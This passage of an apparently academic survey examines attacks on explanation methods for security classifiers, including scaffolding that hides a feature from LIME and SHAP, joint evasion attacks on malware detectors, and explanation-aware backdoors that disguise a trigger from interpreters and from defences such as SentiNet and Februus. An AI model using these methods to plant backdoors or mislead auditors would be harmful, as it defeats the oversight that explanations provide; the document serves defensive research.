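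$$f = \max\big(0,\; 3a + 2b - 6(c_1 + \dots + c_k)\big)$$

A file with *a*, *b* and all *k* benign traits scores 0, because any one benign trait cancels both suspicious ones. With a zero baseline, *a* affects the score only if it is added before all the benign traits, which happens in one of every *k* + 1 orders. The exact Shapley values are therefore 3/(*k* + 1) for *a* and 2/(*k* + 1) for *b*. LIME, with equal weight on all copies, gives them $3/2^k$ and $2/2^k$.

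| Benign traits | SHAP for *a* and *b* | LIME for *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.006 and 0.004 |

As redundant benign traits are added, both maps approach the all-zero map that a harmless file gets. LIME's evidence disappears much faster because almost every altered copy of the file still contains at least one benign trait. These results are calculated for an invented detector, and a real one may not let a single trait cancel everything else. They still show that an attacker can, in principle, defeat these interpreters without detecting their queries or controlling their data.

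### Sampling closer to real data

Scaffolding works because the interpreter's queries look artificial. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua and colleagues, 2020) replaced LIME's random copies with rows from a generative network trained to imitate real tables. In tests against black-box and white-box attacks, this version detected biased behaviour more accurately than ordinary LIME. In the example with five pairs, if the sampler keeps every pair in agreement, the detector can't recognise the queries as artificial, and the map puts all the weight on race.

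Other researchers have applied the idea to images and text. Ademi and colleagues' method, POMELO, uses generative models to change a whole image while keeping it realistic. Related features tend to change together, so the altered images avoid many of the impossible combinations that LIME produces. The researchers tested POMELO for explanation quality, diversity, closeness to the original, realism and the computation required. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants of a sentence, with one controlled change in each. It compares its explanations with words that people had marked as important. A method can do well on these tests of quality without resisting an attacker.

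Realistic sampling could also help against a malicious file. Suppose the nine benign traits in the last example nearly always appear together in real software. A sampler that has learned this would remove all nine at once, as if they were a single trait, and the weights on *a* and *b* would return to 1.5 and 1. An attacker could respond by collecting benign traits from unrelated programs, because those traits would not regularly appear together.

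POMELO may also be less suited to files built to evade detection, because it aims to produce realistic copies of realistic inputs. Ademi and colleagues say that an unusual input may lead to unusual copies, and they leave the explanation of such inputs to future work. A malicious file with an odd collection of benign traits may be such an input. The sampler also needs the classifier's training data or something similar, which a detector's developer has but an outside auditor may not.

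Carmichael and Scheirer instead look for signs that a model responds differently to the interpreter's queries. They use conditional anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that are unusual for the kind of input that produced them. One algorithm, CAD-Detect, uses it to find concealment, and another, CAD-Defend, reduces the effect on the explanation. They report success at both tasks on real data with LIME and SHAP. But a classifier that was not built to fool the interpreter has no switch between two models to detect, even when its input is malicious.

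*SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP and repeats the COMPAS test from Slack and colleagues. Combining interpreters may help somewhat because, as Baniecki and Biecek note, an attack on one may leave others intact. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP are an awkward pair for this purpose, because both depend on scores for artificial copies of an input, and one detector could learn to recognise both kinds of copy.

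### Exact Shapley values and background checks

Many security classifiers consist of decision trees. For these, TreeSHAP (TreeExplainer in the SHAP library) can compute Shapley values from the structure of the trees without sampling subsets of features. Two runs with the same background data give the same map, so an attacker cannot blame a changed map on random variation. TreeSHAP also needs access to the trees themselves, so a company cannot wrap a secret detector around a tree model and have TreeSHAP explain the combination as a black box.

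Computing SHAP values exactly does not make the combinations of features realistic. The SHAP weights of 0.21 and 0.79 in the scaffolding example are already exact, so a scaffold built entirely from trees could still mislead TreeSHAP when TreeSHAP uses background data. The values in the example with nine benign traits are also exact. More generally, *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME can fail to identify locally important features reliably, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

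TreeSHAP does not prevent biased sampling either. Laberge and colleagues used it in attacks that achieved median reductions of about 90% on the Portuguese bank data and about 50% on Communities and Crime. Their method does not cover TreeSHAP's other mode, which takes no background data, so the company has no opportunity to choose a misleading sample.

For users who do need a background, *SensX* warns that the choice can substantially change Kernel SHAP's attributions and may be hard to justify. An auditor can prevent the fraud in Laberge and colleagues' scenario by drawing the sample independently, or make it harder by comparing the records' features as well as their scores. A security team usually chooses its own background, so it is more likely to hide evidence by accident than to be deceived this way.

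Computing each map with several backgrounds would reveal some of these cases, including the toy file (1, 1, 1). But the map of a harmless file with traits *a* and *c* also changes, from (0, 0, 0) to (1.5, 0, −1.5), so an alarm triggered by any difference between the maps would flag both files.

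## Experiments on malware, intrusion and phishing data

An attack is useful to a malware author only if it works on security data, changes only the file, and fools both the classifier and the interpreter. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) designed such an attack in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*. It assumes an attacker who can only send queries, and it targets gradient-based interpreters, such as gradient saliency and IG.

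The attack has two versions. The I attack, which is prediction-preserving, changes the explanation but keeps the classifier's verdict. The CI attack is a joint attack that aims to compromise the integrity of the classifier and the interpreter at the same time, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022).

### Learning what a normal explanation looks like

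In both versions, the attacker starts with a small set of samples and their explanations. Real samples fill only a small part of the space of possible feature combinations. An app that sends text messages, for example, usually also requests permission to send them. A manifold approximation algorithm learns the shape of the part that real samples occupy, and it can do the same for their attribution maps. This gives the attacker a rough model of which samples are realistic and which maps look normal.

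Next, the attacker searches for the smallest distortion $\delta$ that moves a sample, or its map, to where the attacker wants it. As Mia and Pritom summarise the search, it minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \Delta_{\mathrm{decision}}(x+\delta) \;+\; \Delta_{\mathrm{explanation}}(x+\delta) \;+\; R(\delta)$$

The first term concerns the decision boundary and the second the distance between the altered sample's map and the target. The term $R(\delta)$ keeps the distortion small and confined to a few features. For the distances, the attack uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution *p* differs from another, *q*:

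$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack, like the ADV² attack on image classifiers, adds a penalty for the prediction to a penalty for the explanation. But it targets a distribution of explanation maps rather than the single map that ADV² targets. This suits a malware author, whose file only has to resemble one of many benign files.

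The attacker needs example maps to learn from, but a gradient-based interpreter computes them from the classifier's internals, which this attacker cannot see. A product that displays a map beside every verdict would supply these examples. Otherwise, the attacker would probably have to train a substitute classifier and compute maps from that.

Explanations can also reveal more than what a normal map looks like. Kuppa's follow-up, *Adversarial XAI methods in Cyber Security*, uses counterfactual explanations, which list the changes that would have led to a different verdict, to attack the confidentiality of the classifier and the privacy of its data. For the toy file (1,1,0), the counterfactual is "benign if *c* were present", which gives an attacker the whole evasion attack. The follow-up does not retest the joint attack.

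Kuppa and Le-Khac report that their method fooled the interpreter alone, and the interpreter and classifier together, on three security datasets. For the I attack, Mia and Pritom cite a minimum success rate of 97.5% on 1,000 test samples from Drebin, a collection of Android apps.

### An attempt to repeat the attack

Mia and Pritom had no code from the original study, so they rebuilt the attack from its description. They used four public datasets:

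| Dataset | Benign | Malicious | Features kept (categorical + numerical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 134,850 | 100,945 | 10 + 9 |
| Malware | 140,849 | 75,503 | 1 + 28 |
| Network intrusions | 5,273 | 4,264 | 3 + 5 |
| Online shops, real and fraudulent | 561 | 579 | 9 + 3 |

For each dataset, the researchers trained a small neural network and attacked 50 test samples. The interpreters were IG and DeepLIFT, which passes credit for the score back through the network's layers. An attack counted as a success if the predicted class stayed the same and the KL divergence between the new map and the target map was below 0.05.

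The attack succeeded on four of the 50 online shops (8%) and on no samples in the other three datasets. It was also slow, taking 1.87 hours for the 50 shops and 22.13 hours for the 50 malware samples, or about 27 minutes per malware sample. In the successful example that Mia and Pritom show, the attack changed the length of the shop's domain name to a number with a decimal part, which no real domain name can have.

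Chance cannot explain the gap between 0% and 97.5%. If the true success rate were above 6%, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be less than 5%. The two experiments must differ in the attack, the data or the definition of success.

The data could partly explain this. In the illustrated case, the attack changed only numerical features, and the shop data has three. An attacker who can adjust three features has little control over a map with 12 entries. But the malware dataset kept 28 numerical features, and the attack failed there every time.

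The definition of success is less likely to be the cause, because a threshold of 0.05 is lenient. KL divergence compares distributions, so each map must first be converted to positive shares that sum to 1. If the target map gives two features 45% and 55% of the importance, a forged map that gives them 60% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.045 and passes, even though it reverses their ranking. The maps (3, 2, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0) have a divergence of zero because they convert to the same shares. An online overview from the German AI research centre DFKI lists the original study among those that report success rates based on predefined thresholds. A different threshold can produce a very different rate from the same maps.

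Even the illustrated success is doubtful. Mia and Pritom compared the order of the features before and after the attack with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order has not changed, and got 0.975. In a list of 12 features, three or four swaps between neighbours produce about that much change. An attack that reorders the features so little can meet the threshold only if the target map was already close to the original.

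The simplest explanation may be that the rebuilt attack differs from the original in some detail missing from the description. The original result could still be correct, but it lacks independent support.

The failure also concerns only the I attack. Mia and Pritom did not run the joint CI attack, so they have not refuted it. Results for one attack are a poor guide to the other. An I attack on a malicious file leaves the score high, so completeness keeps IG's map from matching a benign file's. The CI attack avoids this conflict, but it has to move the file across the decision boundary.

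Readers of the later literature could easily miss the CI version, because DFKI's overview lists the study among attacks that keep the prediction fixed, not among those that change it.

### When the attacker owns the detector

Mia and Pritom tried five more attacks on the same datasets, using logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and two neural networks. In four of them, someone who controls the model or the audit hides a feature that the model relies on, while the fifth attack changes the input.

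| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | The model | Hid the feature on every dataset and model |
| Output shuffling | The model's scores | Hid the feature in one of three variants |
| Makrut | The model's parameters | Reduced the feature's weight on every dataset |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's background data | Clear effects with some versions of SHAP, erratic ones with others |
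| Genetic attack on SHAP | The input | Hardly changed the order of the features |
| Rebuilt I attack | The input | 8% on one dataset, 0% on three |

In the table, attackers mostly succeeded when they could change the model and mostly failed when they could change only the input.

A security supplier might want to hide from customers that its classifier relies on a feature attackers can easily change. In the phishing data, every benign address used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, but about half of the malicious ones did not. A classifier can score well on these data by relying heavily on that one feature, but a phisher can defeat it by setting up HTTPS.

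The scaffolding attack detects the interpreter's artificial copies because they break relationships among features, and it uses a harmless model to classify them. Mia and Pritom removed many of these relationships before training by dropping features whose correlation with another feature exceeded 0.35. The attack still worked in every case, so the weaker relationships that remained were enough to detect the copies.

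In the shop data, the feature to hide was whether the domain was new. Of the 579 fraudulent shops, 504 had new domains, compared with 86 of the 561 real ones. LIME always ranked this feature third for the openly biased neural network, but it dropped out of the top five after scaffolding. SHAP ranked it first more than 60% of the time before scaffolding and lower afterward.

The experiment on intrusion data tests scaffolding on network traffic. The part of the model that looks for artificial copies classed 256 test records, fewer than one in ten, as artificial. The harmless model would classify those records. An operator who checked this intrusion detector with LIME or SHAP would mostly see explanations of the harmless model, even though it decides less than a tenth of the traffic.

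Makrut retrains a model so that its labels stay the same but its probabilities mislead LIME. On the intrusion data, it cut the average weight of the feature "has failed logins" from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first place to third. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, also fell from 82.1 to 76.9. On the other datasets, the score stayed about the same. A customer who measures a detector's performance before and after an update might notice the drop but would not learn its cause.

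Output shuffling starts from a model that ignores the sensitive feature, then swaps the scores of neighbouring candidates depending on that feature. On the phishing data, SHAP ranked HTTPS second for the openly biased XGBoost model but last, with an importance near zero, for the swapping variant. Two other variants, one that swaps aggressively and one that swaps at random 70% of the time, did not hide the feature's influence. Mia and Pritom list using several interpreters as the defence against this attack, but when they tried Kernel SHAP and LIME, the results were similar to the first interpreter's.

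Mia and Pritom report that when they tested biased sampling with logistic regression on the intrusion data, the importance of "has failed logins" fell by 200% and changed direction. Taken literally, a fall of 200% turns a value of *v* into −*v*, so the feature matters as much as before, with the opposite sign. A chart showing only the size of each feature's importance would not show this change. With TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP, the feature's importance stayed stable while that of other features changed. Laberge and colleagues had obtained large reductions with TreeSHAP, so the attack's success appears to depend on the data and set-up as well as the interpreter.

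### Why a linear detector's map is hard to clean

The genetic attack on SHAP, which Mia and Pritom call data poisoning, is closer to what a malware author could do. It mutates a record's numerical values and keeps the mutations that bring the SHAP map closer to a target, measured by L1 distance and feature order. In their example, they tried to reduce the importance of one feature of a malicious file classified by logistic regression. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.92, and in the other cases it was between 0.95 and 1. Some features ended up with values far above any in the original data.

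For logistic regression, there is a simple reason why the map resists. Before it converts its score into a probability, the model computes a weighted sum of the features. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature *i* and $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the background data, SHAP's map for the weighted sum is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

No other feature appears in the formula, so an attacker can change an entry only by changing that feature, and a large change in the entry requires a large change in the feature. This probably explains at least some of the implausible values.

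Removing the maximum from the toy detector makes it linear, with score 3*a* + 2*b* − 6*c*. The malicious file (1,1,1) then scores −1 and passes as benign, but its map is (3, 2, −6) under both SHAP and IG. With the maximum in place, IG's map was empty. If malware needs *a* and *b* to work, its author cannot remove their entries from a linear detector's map by adding anything else to the file.

Even this map is only a clue, because harmless files with mixed traits can have similar ones.

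A linear detector also makes more mistakes. On the intrusion data, logistic regression was right 74.6% of the time and XGBoost 86.8%. On the malware data, the figures were 90.7% for logistic regression and 97.7% for the better neural network. On the phishing data, they were 99.1% and 99.9%, and the unrounded figures give the linear model about twelve times as many errors. A defender who chose a linear model for its faithful explanation maps would therefore have many more wrong verdicts to find.

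### Explanations when the attacker ignores them

Most real attackers may not think about the explanation at all, but their changes could still show up in it. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measured how SHAP values change under ordinary evasion. It used a phishing dataset and three network traffic datasets: UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT (from internet-connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic). The main classifiers were XGBoost and random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

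Two of the attacks use only the classifier's scores. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring how the score changes. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that improve the attack. Neither could change a feature by more than 0.3 standard deviations.

For each feature, the drift at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute change in its SHAP value. With $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ as the average drift over all features, Rajhans and Khawarev define an Explainability Stability Index (ESI):

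$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

A second index gives the classifier's average accuracy over the same range of budgets.

| Dataset | Classifier | Average accuracy under ZOO | Average accuracy under Square Attack | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
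| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

XGBoost looks almost immune to ZOO but very vulnerable to Square Attack. The score of a tree-based classifier stays constant until an input crosses a split threshold, then jumps. ZOO's small changes rarely cross a threshold, so it usually measures a gradient of zero and moves in an arbitrary direction. Giving ZOO ten times as many rounds did not help it on the phishing data. A joint attack that follows gradients, as ADV² does, would have the same trouble with trees, so an attacker would need some form of random search for both the score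 and the explanation map.

Rajhans and Khawarev note XGBoost's low ESI. They conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still distort the explanation, because ZOO's changes hardly affected the verdicts but still shifted the SHAP values.

The ESI supports a narrower claim, about how early the drift occurs as the budget grows. It would be 0.5 if the drift grew steadily with the budget, and close to zero if the drift reached its final level at once and stayed there. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten evenly spaced budgets, starting at zero. With the trapezoidal rule they describe for the accuracy index, the lowest possible ESI for a drift that never falls is therefore 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost scored 0.056 on HIKARI-2021, so a change of about 0.03 standard deviations per feature apparently moved the map as far as a change of 0.3 did.

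The ESI does not measure how far the SHAP values moved, because its formula divides by the final drift. If the values move straight away, the classifier gets the same low score whether they move a tiny amount or a great deal. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this and advise against using the index to compare the size of drift between models.

The researchers also show that XGBoost's SHAP values drift more than the random forest's, but SHAP explains XGBoost in log-odds and the random forest in probabilities. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 is a change of 0.04 in probability but 1.65 in log-odds, so the same change looks about 40 times larger for XGBoost. Most of the ESI values come from single runs. When they repeated the NF-ToN-IoT test with five random seeds, the gap between the two classifiers was 0.025 with a spread of 0.082, which is too uncertain to rank them.

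Independent evidence supports the ranking, however. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) tested explanations on CICIoT2023, another dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Tolay slightly changed selected continuous features, keeping only changes that preserved the predicted class and shifted the classifier's confidence by at most 0.05. The random forest's explanations were the most stable overall. XGBoost mostly kept the order and direction of its attributions, but its top features changed more often and the sizes of its attributions shifted more. These changes resemble noise more than an attack, so the test measures how stable the explanations are without an attacker.

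The random forest's maps were steadier than XGBoost's but took longer to compute. TreeSHAP took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 records for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost. Computing the random forest's maps may take too long for a security team that has to explain millions of flows.

Neither the ESI nor Tolay's stability measures show how close a new map is to the maps of real benign files, so a defender cannot use them to determine whether drift hides or exposes an attack.

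Explanation maps can also look unusual when there is no attack. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) compares five interpreters on Android malware, using three quality measures and five datasets. In one task, classifiers identify the family a malicious app belongs to. On the hardest dataset, the best classifier was right 81% of the time, so nearly one in five explanations was for a wrong answer, even without an attack. An analyst looking for manipulated maps has to distinguish them from the maps these ordinary errors produce.

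### Records that no flow could produce

Rajhans and Khawarev let their attacks change every feature independently, and they warn that some of the resulting records could not exist. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. An attack might lower the packets to 8, raise the bytes to 6,000 and leave the average at 500, when the real average would be 750. The classifier still scores the impossible record because it receives only a list of numbers.

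Categorical features cause a similar problem. UNSW-NB15 stores the protocol, service and state of each connection as text. Rajhans and Khawarev number the possible values of each and rescale these numbers along with the other features. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations can then give a connection a protocol number that falls between those of two protocols.

Most of the features in their phishing data take only two or three values. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the largest allowed change turns a 0 into 0.15. This has no effect if a decision tree splits the feature at 0.5, but if the tree splits it just above 0, the record takes the wrong branch, and the verdict and the map may both change because of a value that no web page can have. Some of the early drift in XGBoost's maps could come from such cases, and an attacker with a real web page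 could not reproduce that drift.

A defender could recompute the dependent fields and reject any record with inconsistent values. This would stop many attacks that edit feature values directly, but it would not stop a real attacker, because the packets they send always produce consistent values.

Attackers can change some kinds of data more freely than others. Rajhans and Khawarev consider phishing the most realistic setting for unrestricted changes, because the attacker builds the page and chooses most of the address. An intruder can shape the traffic the attacking machine sends, but the victim's machine generates the replies, and the bytes in both directions are features.

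These restrictions affect the explanation as much as the verdict. If features the attacker cannot change have large entries in the map, the attacker has to make the classifier stop responding to them, as the toy detector stops responding to *a* and *b* once *c* is present. Whether this is possible depends on the classifier, and it is impossible if the classifier is linear.

### From feature values to a working sample

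An attack on feature values produces a list of numbers. To use it, a malware author would have to find a program that has those feature values and still works. Researchers distinguish the "problem space" of actual files and network flows from the feature space, where most experiments take place. Rajhans and Khawarev credit Pierazzi and colleagues with formalising the limits that the problem space imposes.

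Rounding alone can undo an attack. Projected gradient descent can get the toy file past the detector as (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), but the nearest real file is (1, 1, 0), which is the file the attacker started with. A better attack would search only whole numbers, but then there is no gradient to follow, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

Adding one benign trait to a real program often adds others, such as further function calls or network addresses, and each is a separate feature with its own entry in the map. An attacker who aims for one combination of verdict and explanation may therefore get another. To check, the attacker has to build the file, extract its features again, and run both the classifier and the interpreter on them.

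Success rates on feature values may overstate or understate what a real attacker could achieve. Impossible records and fractional domain names inflate those rates. But the experiments also impose limits that no malware author has to respect. Rajhans and Khawarev stop at 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and Kuppa and Le-Khac look for the smallest distortion. A malware author who can add any amount of harmless material may succeed where an attack limited to small changes fails.

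## Experiments with backdoored models

A malware author who can change only the file has to search for an alteration that fools both the classifier and the interpreter, and repeat the search for each new file. When Noppel ran a search of this kind on a batch of ten pictures, with a ResNet classifier and Grad-CAM, it took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who can tamper with the classifier beforehand can skip the search by planting a backdoor. Any input with a small trigger then gets the label and explanation the attacker chose.

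Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger built models of this kind in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They published a fuller set of tests in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023).

### Training the backdoor

The attacker starts with a well-trained network and trains it further on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs with the trigger. For an input *x* with label *y*, the loss is

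$$L(x,y;\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, d\big(g(x;f_\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

The backdoor attack's objective adds a prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, to the distance between the input's explanation map and $r_x$, the map the attacker wants for it. ADV², the joint attack on untampered image classifiers, minimises a similar sum by changing one input, whereas the backdoor attack changes the network's weights, $\theta$, so one round of training works for every later input.

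For clean inputs, *y* is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original network's map, which keeps the tampered model's behaviour normal. For inputs with the trigger, both depend on the attacker's aim:

| Aim | Label *y* | Target map $r_x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Correct | Chosen by the attacker |
| Red herring | The attacker's | Chosen by the attacker |
| Full disguise | The attacker's | The original network's map of the input without the trigger |

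These are prediction-preserving, dual and explanation-preserving attacks in the classification used earlier. As in ADV², training needs second derivatives, so Noppel and colleagues replace the ReLUs with softplus units during training and restore the ReLUs afterwards.

### A backdoor in the toy detector

The toy detector shows how a model can hide its own trigger. Let *t* be 1 if a file carries the trigger, and let *u* be a harmless trait. The attacker replaces the detector with

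$$f = (1-s)\,\max(0,\,3a+2b-6c) + 0.1\,s\,u, \qquad s = \min(1,\,1000t)$$

Without the trigger, *s* is 0 and the model behaves exactly like the original detector, so no test on clean files can reveal the change. When the trigger is present, *s* is 1 and the score is at most 0.1, so the model classifies every file that contains it as benign.

For a malicious file with *a*, *b*, *u* and the trigger, the interpreters give these maps, using a zero baseline:

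| Interpreter | *a* | *b* | *u* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| IG | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.0025 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | 1 | 0.05 | −2.45 |

Gradient saliency and IG both attribute the score almost entirely to the harmless trait. The score changes with the trigger only while *t* is between 0 and 0.001, a range that contains no real files. Gradient saliency measures the slope at *t* = 1, where the score no longer changes, and only a thousandth of IG's path lies in the range where the score does change.

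SHAP exposes the trigger because it compares the model's scores with and without the trigger. But someone who controls the model can also mislead SHAP by scaffolding, and the Makrut attack includes a backdoor against LIME.

### Results on pictures

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The original network, a ResNet with 20 layers, labelled 91.9% of test pictures correctly. The trigger was a white square with a black border, covering 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the picture). The attacker's label was "automobile".

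Noppel and colleagues attacked gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a CAM variant that passes relevance back through the network's layers. The table lists results in that order. In the red-herring row, the target map is a square.

| Aim | Accuracy without the trigger | Labels with the trigger | Distance from the target map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 91.7 / 91.6 / 91.3% | 81.6 / 89.3 / 88.8% correct | 0.120 / 0.043 / 0.057 |
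| Red herring | 91.7 / 91.7 / 91.7% | 100 / 100 / 100% changed | 0.031 / 0.029 / 0.029 |
| Full disguise | 91.6 / 91.3 / 90.9% | 100 / 99.9 / 99.8% changed | 0.612 / 0.113 / 0.121 |

The joint backdoors reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, which a customer would be unlikely to notice. Backdoors meant to change only the explanation harmed the predictions more, because the trigger caused mistakes that the attacker did not want.

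The distances are mean squared differences. The researchers rescale each Grad-CAM map to mean 0 and variance 1, so unrelated maps would be about 2 apart. A distance of 0.113 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94 between the disguised map and the original. Gradient saliency was again the hardest interpreter to control. The fully disguised model's gradient maps were 0.393 from the original network's even without the trigger, so training had changed those maps too. Noppel and colleagues judge that the maps still look very similar.

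Noppel and colleagues expect an analyst to notice a map that shows a square. They also tried a blurred random pattern, which might make the interpreter look broken, and an inverted version of the original map. With these targets, the trigger still changed at least 99.4% of labels. The results show that an attacker can closely control the map, but only full disguise produces maps that a viewer would normally expect.

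A single model can hold several backdoors. In one test, four coloured shapes each triggered a different target map. An explanation-only backdoor can also hide an ordinary evasion attack. In another test, PGD changed the label while the backdoor controlled the Grad-CAM map. On pictures of dogs, PGD succeeded 70.3% of the time without the trigger and 65.7% to 68.3% with it.

Results on German traffic signs were similar. The joint backdoors changed at least 99.9% of labels, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to between 95.9% and 97.8%.

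### The Android malware test

For malware, Noppel and colleagues dismissed full disguise because the original explanation map would reveal that the file is malicious. They instead tested a red herring attack on an extended version of the Drebin collection, with 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious Android apps. They trained the classifier on apps up to 2014, tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, and used gradient saliency as the interpreter.

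The trigger was ten network addresses that were rare in the training data. An app can contain an address without using it, so adding the trigger does not change what the app does. The target map highlighted the ten features most common in benign apps.

With the trigger, the model classified every malicious test app as benign. On average, the ten most important features in the new maps matched 99.9% of the attacker's ten, so only about one app in a hundred could have had even one feature missing. About 98% or more of the apps therefore fooled both the classifier and the interpreter. The image studies of untampered models do not report such a joint rate.

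In one example, the explanation map for a malicious app without the trigger highlighted calls that read the phone's location and calls that run other programs. With the trigger, it highlighted internet access and the standard entries for starting an app. Three of the ten features appeared in both maps.

The tampering left some traces on clean files:

| Measure without the trigger | Original model | Backdoored model |
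|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall (share of malicious apps caught) | 0.700 | 0.810 |

The F1 score hardly changed, but the balance between precision and recall did. For every 100 malicious apps, the original model would raise about 36 false alarms and the backdoored one about 60. Noppel and colleagues write that the backdoored models favour the benign label, but these figures suggest a shift towards the malicious label. A customer who tracked false alarms would see the increase, although an update without a backdoor could have the same effect.

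The forged maps have another weakness that the test did not examine. The target was the same for every app, so a program could compare maps across apps and look for a group that is nearly identical. The researchers built the target from common features rather than taking it from a real benign app, and they did not measure how closely it resembles real benign maps.

### Backdoors that leave the label alone

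Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, had earlier trained models to change their explanation maps, but not their predictions, when a trigger is present. They describe their attack as the first backdoor on an interpreter, but Baniecki and Biecek list an earlier proposal by Viering and colleagues. That group altered a network's weights to manipulate Grad-CAM and suggested a trigger that would restore the original maps.

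Like the Karlsruhe group's loss, Fang and Choromanska's combines a classification term with a term for the explanation map. In the targeted version, the trigger moves the highlighted area to the picture's border. In the untargeted version, it lowers the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most. The triggers look innocent. Pictures of birds get a common photo filter, and chest X-rays get the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen.

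The trigger successfully altered the map in 84 to nearly 100% of cases with Grad-CAM, 77 to nearly 100% with VisualBackProp (a method that combines the responses of the network's layers) and 44 to 79% with gradient saliency. Fang and Choromanska set a separate success threshold for each type of attack, network and interpreter, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. Noppel and colleagues consider such thresholds subjective and report distances instead. Both groups nevertheless found gradient saliency the hardest to manipulate, as did Zhang and colleagues in their main tests on untampered networks.

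Clean accuracy on the bird pictures fell by up to 7.3 percentage points, a larger drop than in the CIFAR-10 tests. Fang and Choromanska also reversed the scheme, so that the model produces correct maps only for users who add the trigger. A supplier could use this version to hide real explanations from customers while its own staff still see them.

### What the attacker must control

Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. Noppel lists several ways to get a tampered model into use. The attacker could publish or sell it, swap it for a working model during a break-in, or run the cloud service that trains it. The model must have the structure the customer expects and perform about as well as an honest one. The attacker also has to get the trigger onto the right inputs, which is easy for malware authors because they write the file.

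An attacker who can only submit files cannot meet these conditions. ADV² exploits weaknesses that an untampered network already has, whereas a backdoor adds a new one. To an untampered detector, the ten addresses in the Android test are just rare features. The near-perfect success rates are therefore much more relevant to a malware author who colludes with a supplier or has broken into its systems than to one working alone.

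File submission could still give an attacker some influence if the supplier trains on the files it receives. Lecture slides from Northeastern University describe how attackers can plant a backdoor in malware classifiers by poisoning their training data. When 1% of the training data was poisoned and the trigger had 30 features, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time on Drebin and 75% on a collection of PDF files. This backdoor changes only the label the classifier assigns. An explanation-aware backdoor is trained with a loss that also compares explanation maps, and someone who only contributes files does not control that loss.

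Noppel has since developed a composite attack that needs less control over training. The attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger controls the label, then forges the explanation later by making small changes to each input. Finding those changes requires a search, which the original backdoor avoided. Noppel also found that the explanation map is harder to forge in parts of an image that the attacker leaves unchanged. If the same is true of software, it would hinder a malware author who cannot change the code that makes the program work.

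Noppel also reports that the group's attacks on LIME and SHAP extend to poisoned data. An attacker therefore does not always need to control the training loss to manipulate explanations, at least with those interpreters.

### Searching for the tampering

Some defences use the explanation to find a backdoor. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights, pastes it onto clean pictures and checks whether the pasted region changes their labels. Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content. Noppel and colleagues tested both defences against an ordinary backdoor and a fully disguised one.

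| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Fully disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between SentiNet's cut-out region and the trigger | 0.71 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean pictures using SentiNet's measurements | 99–100% | 56–65% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

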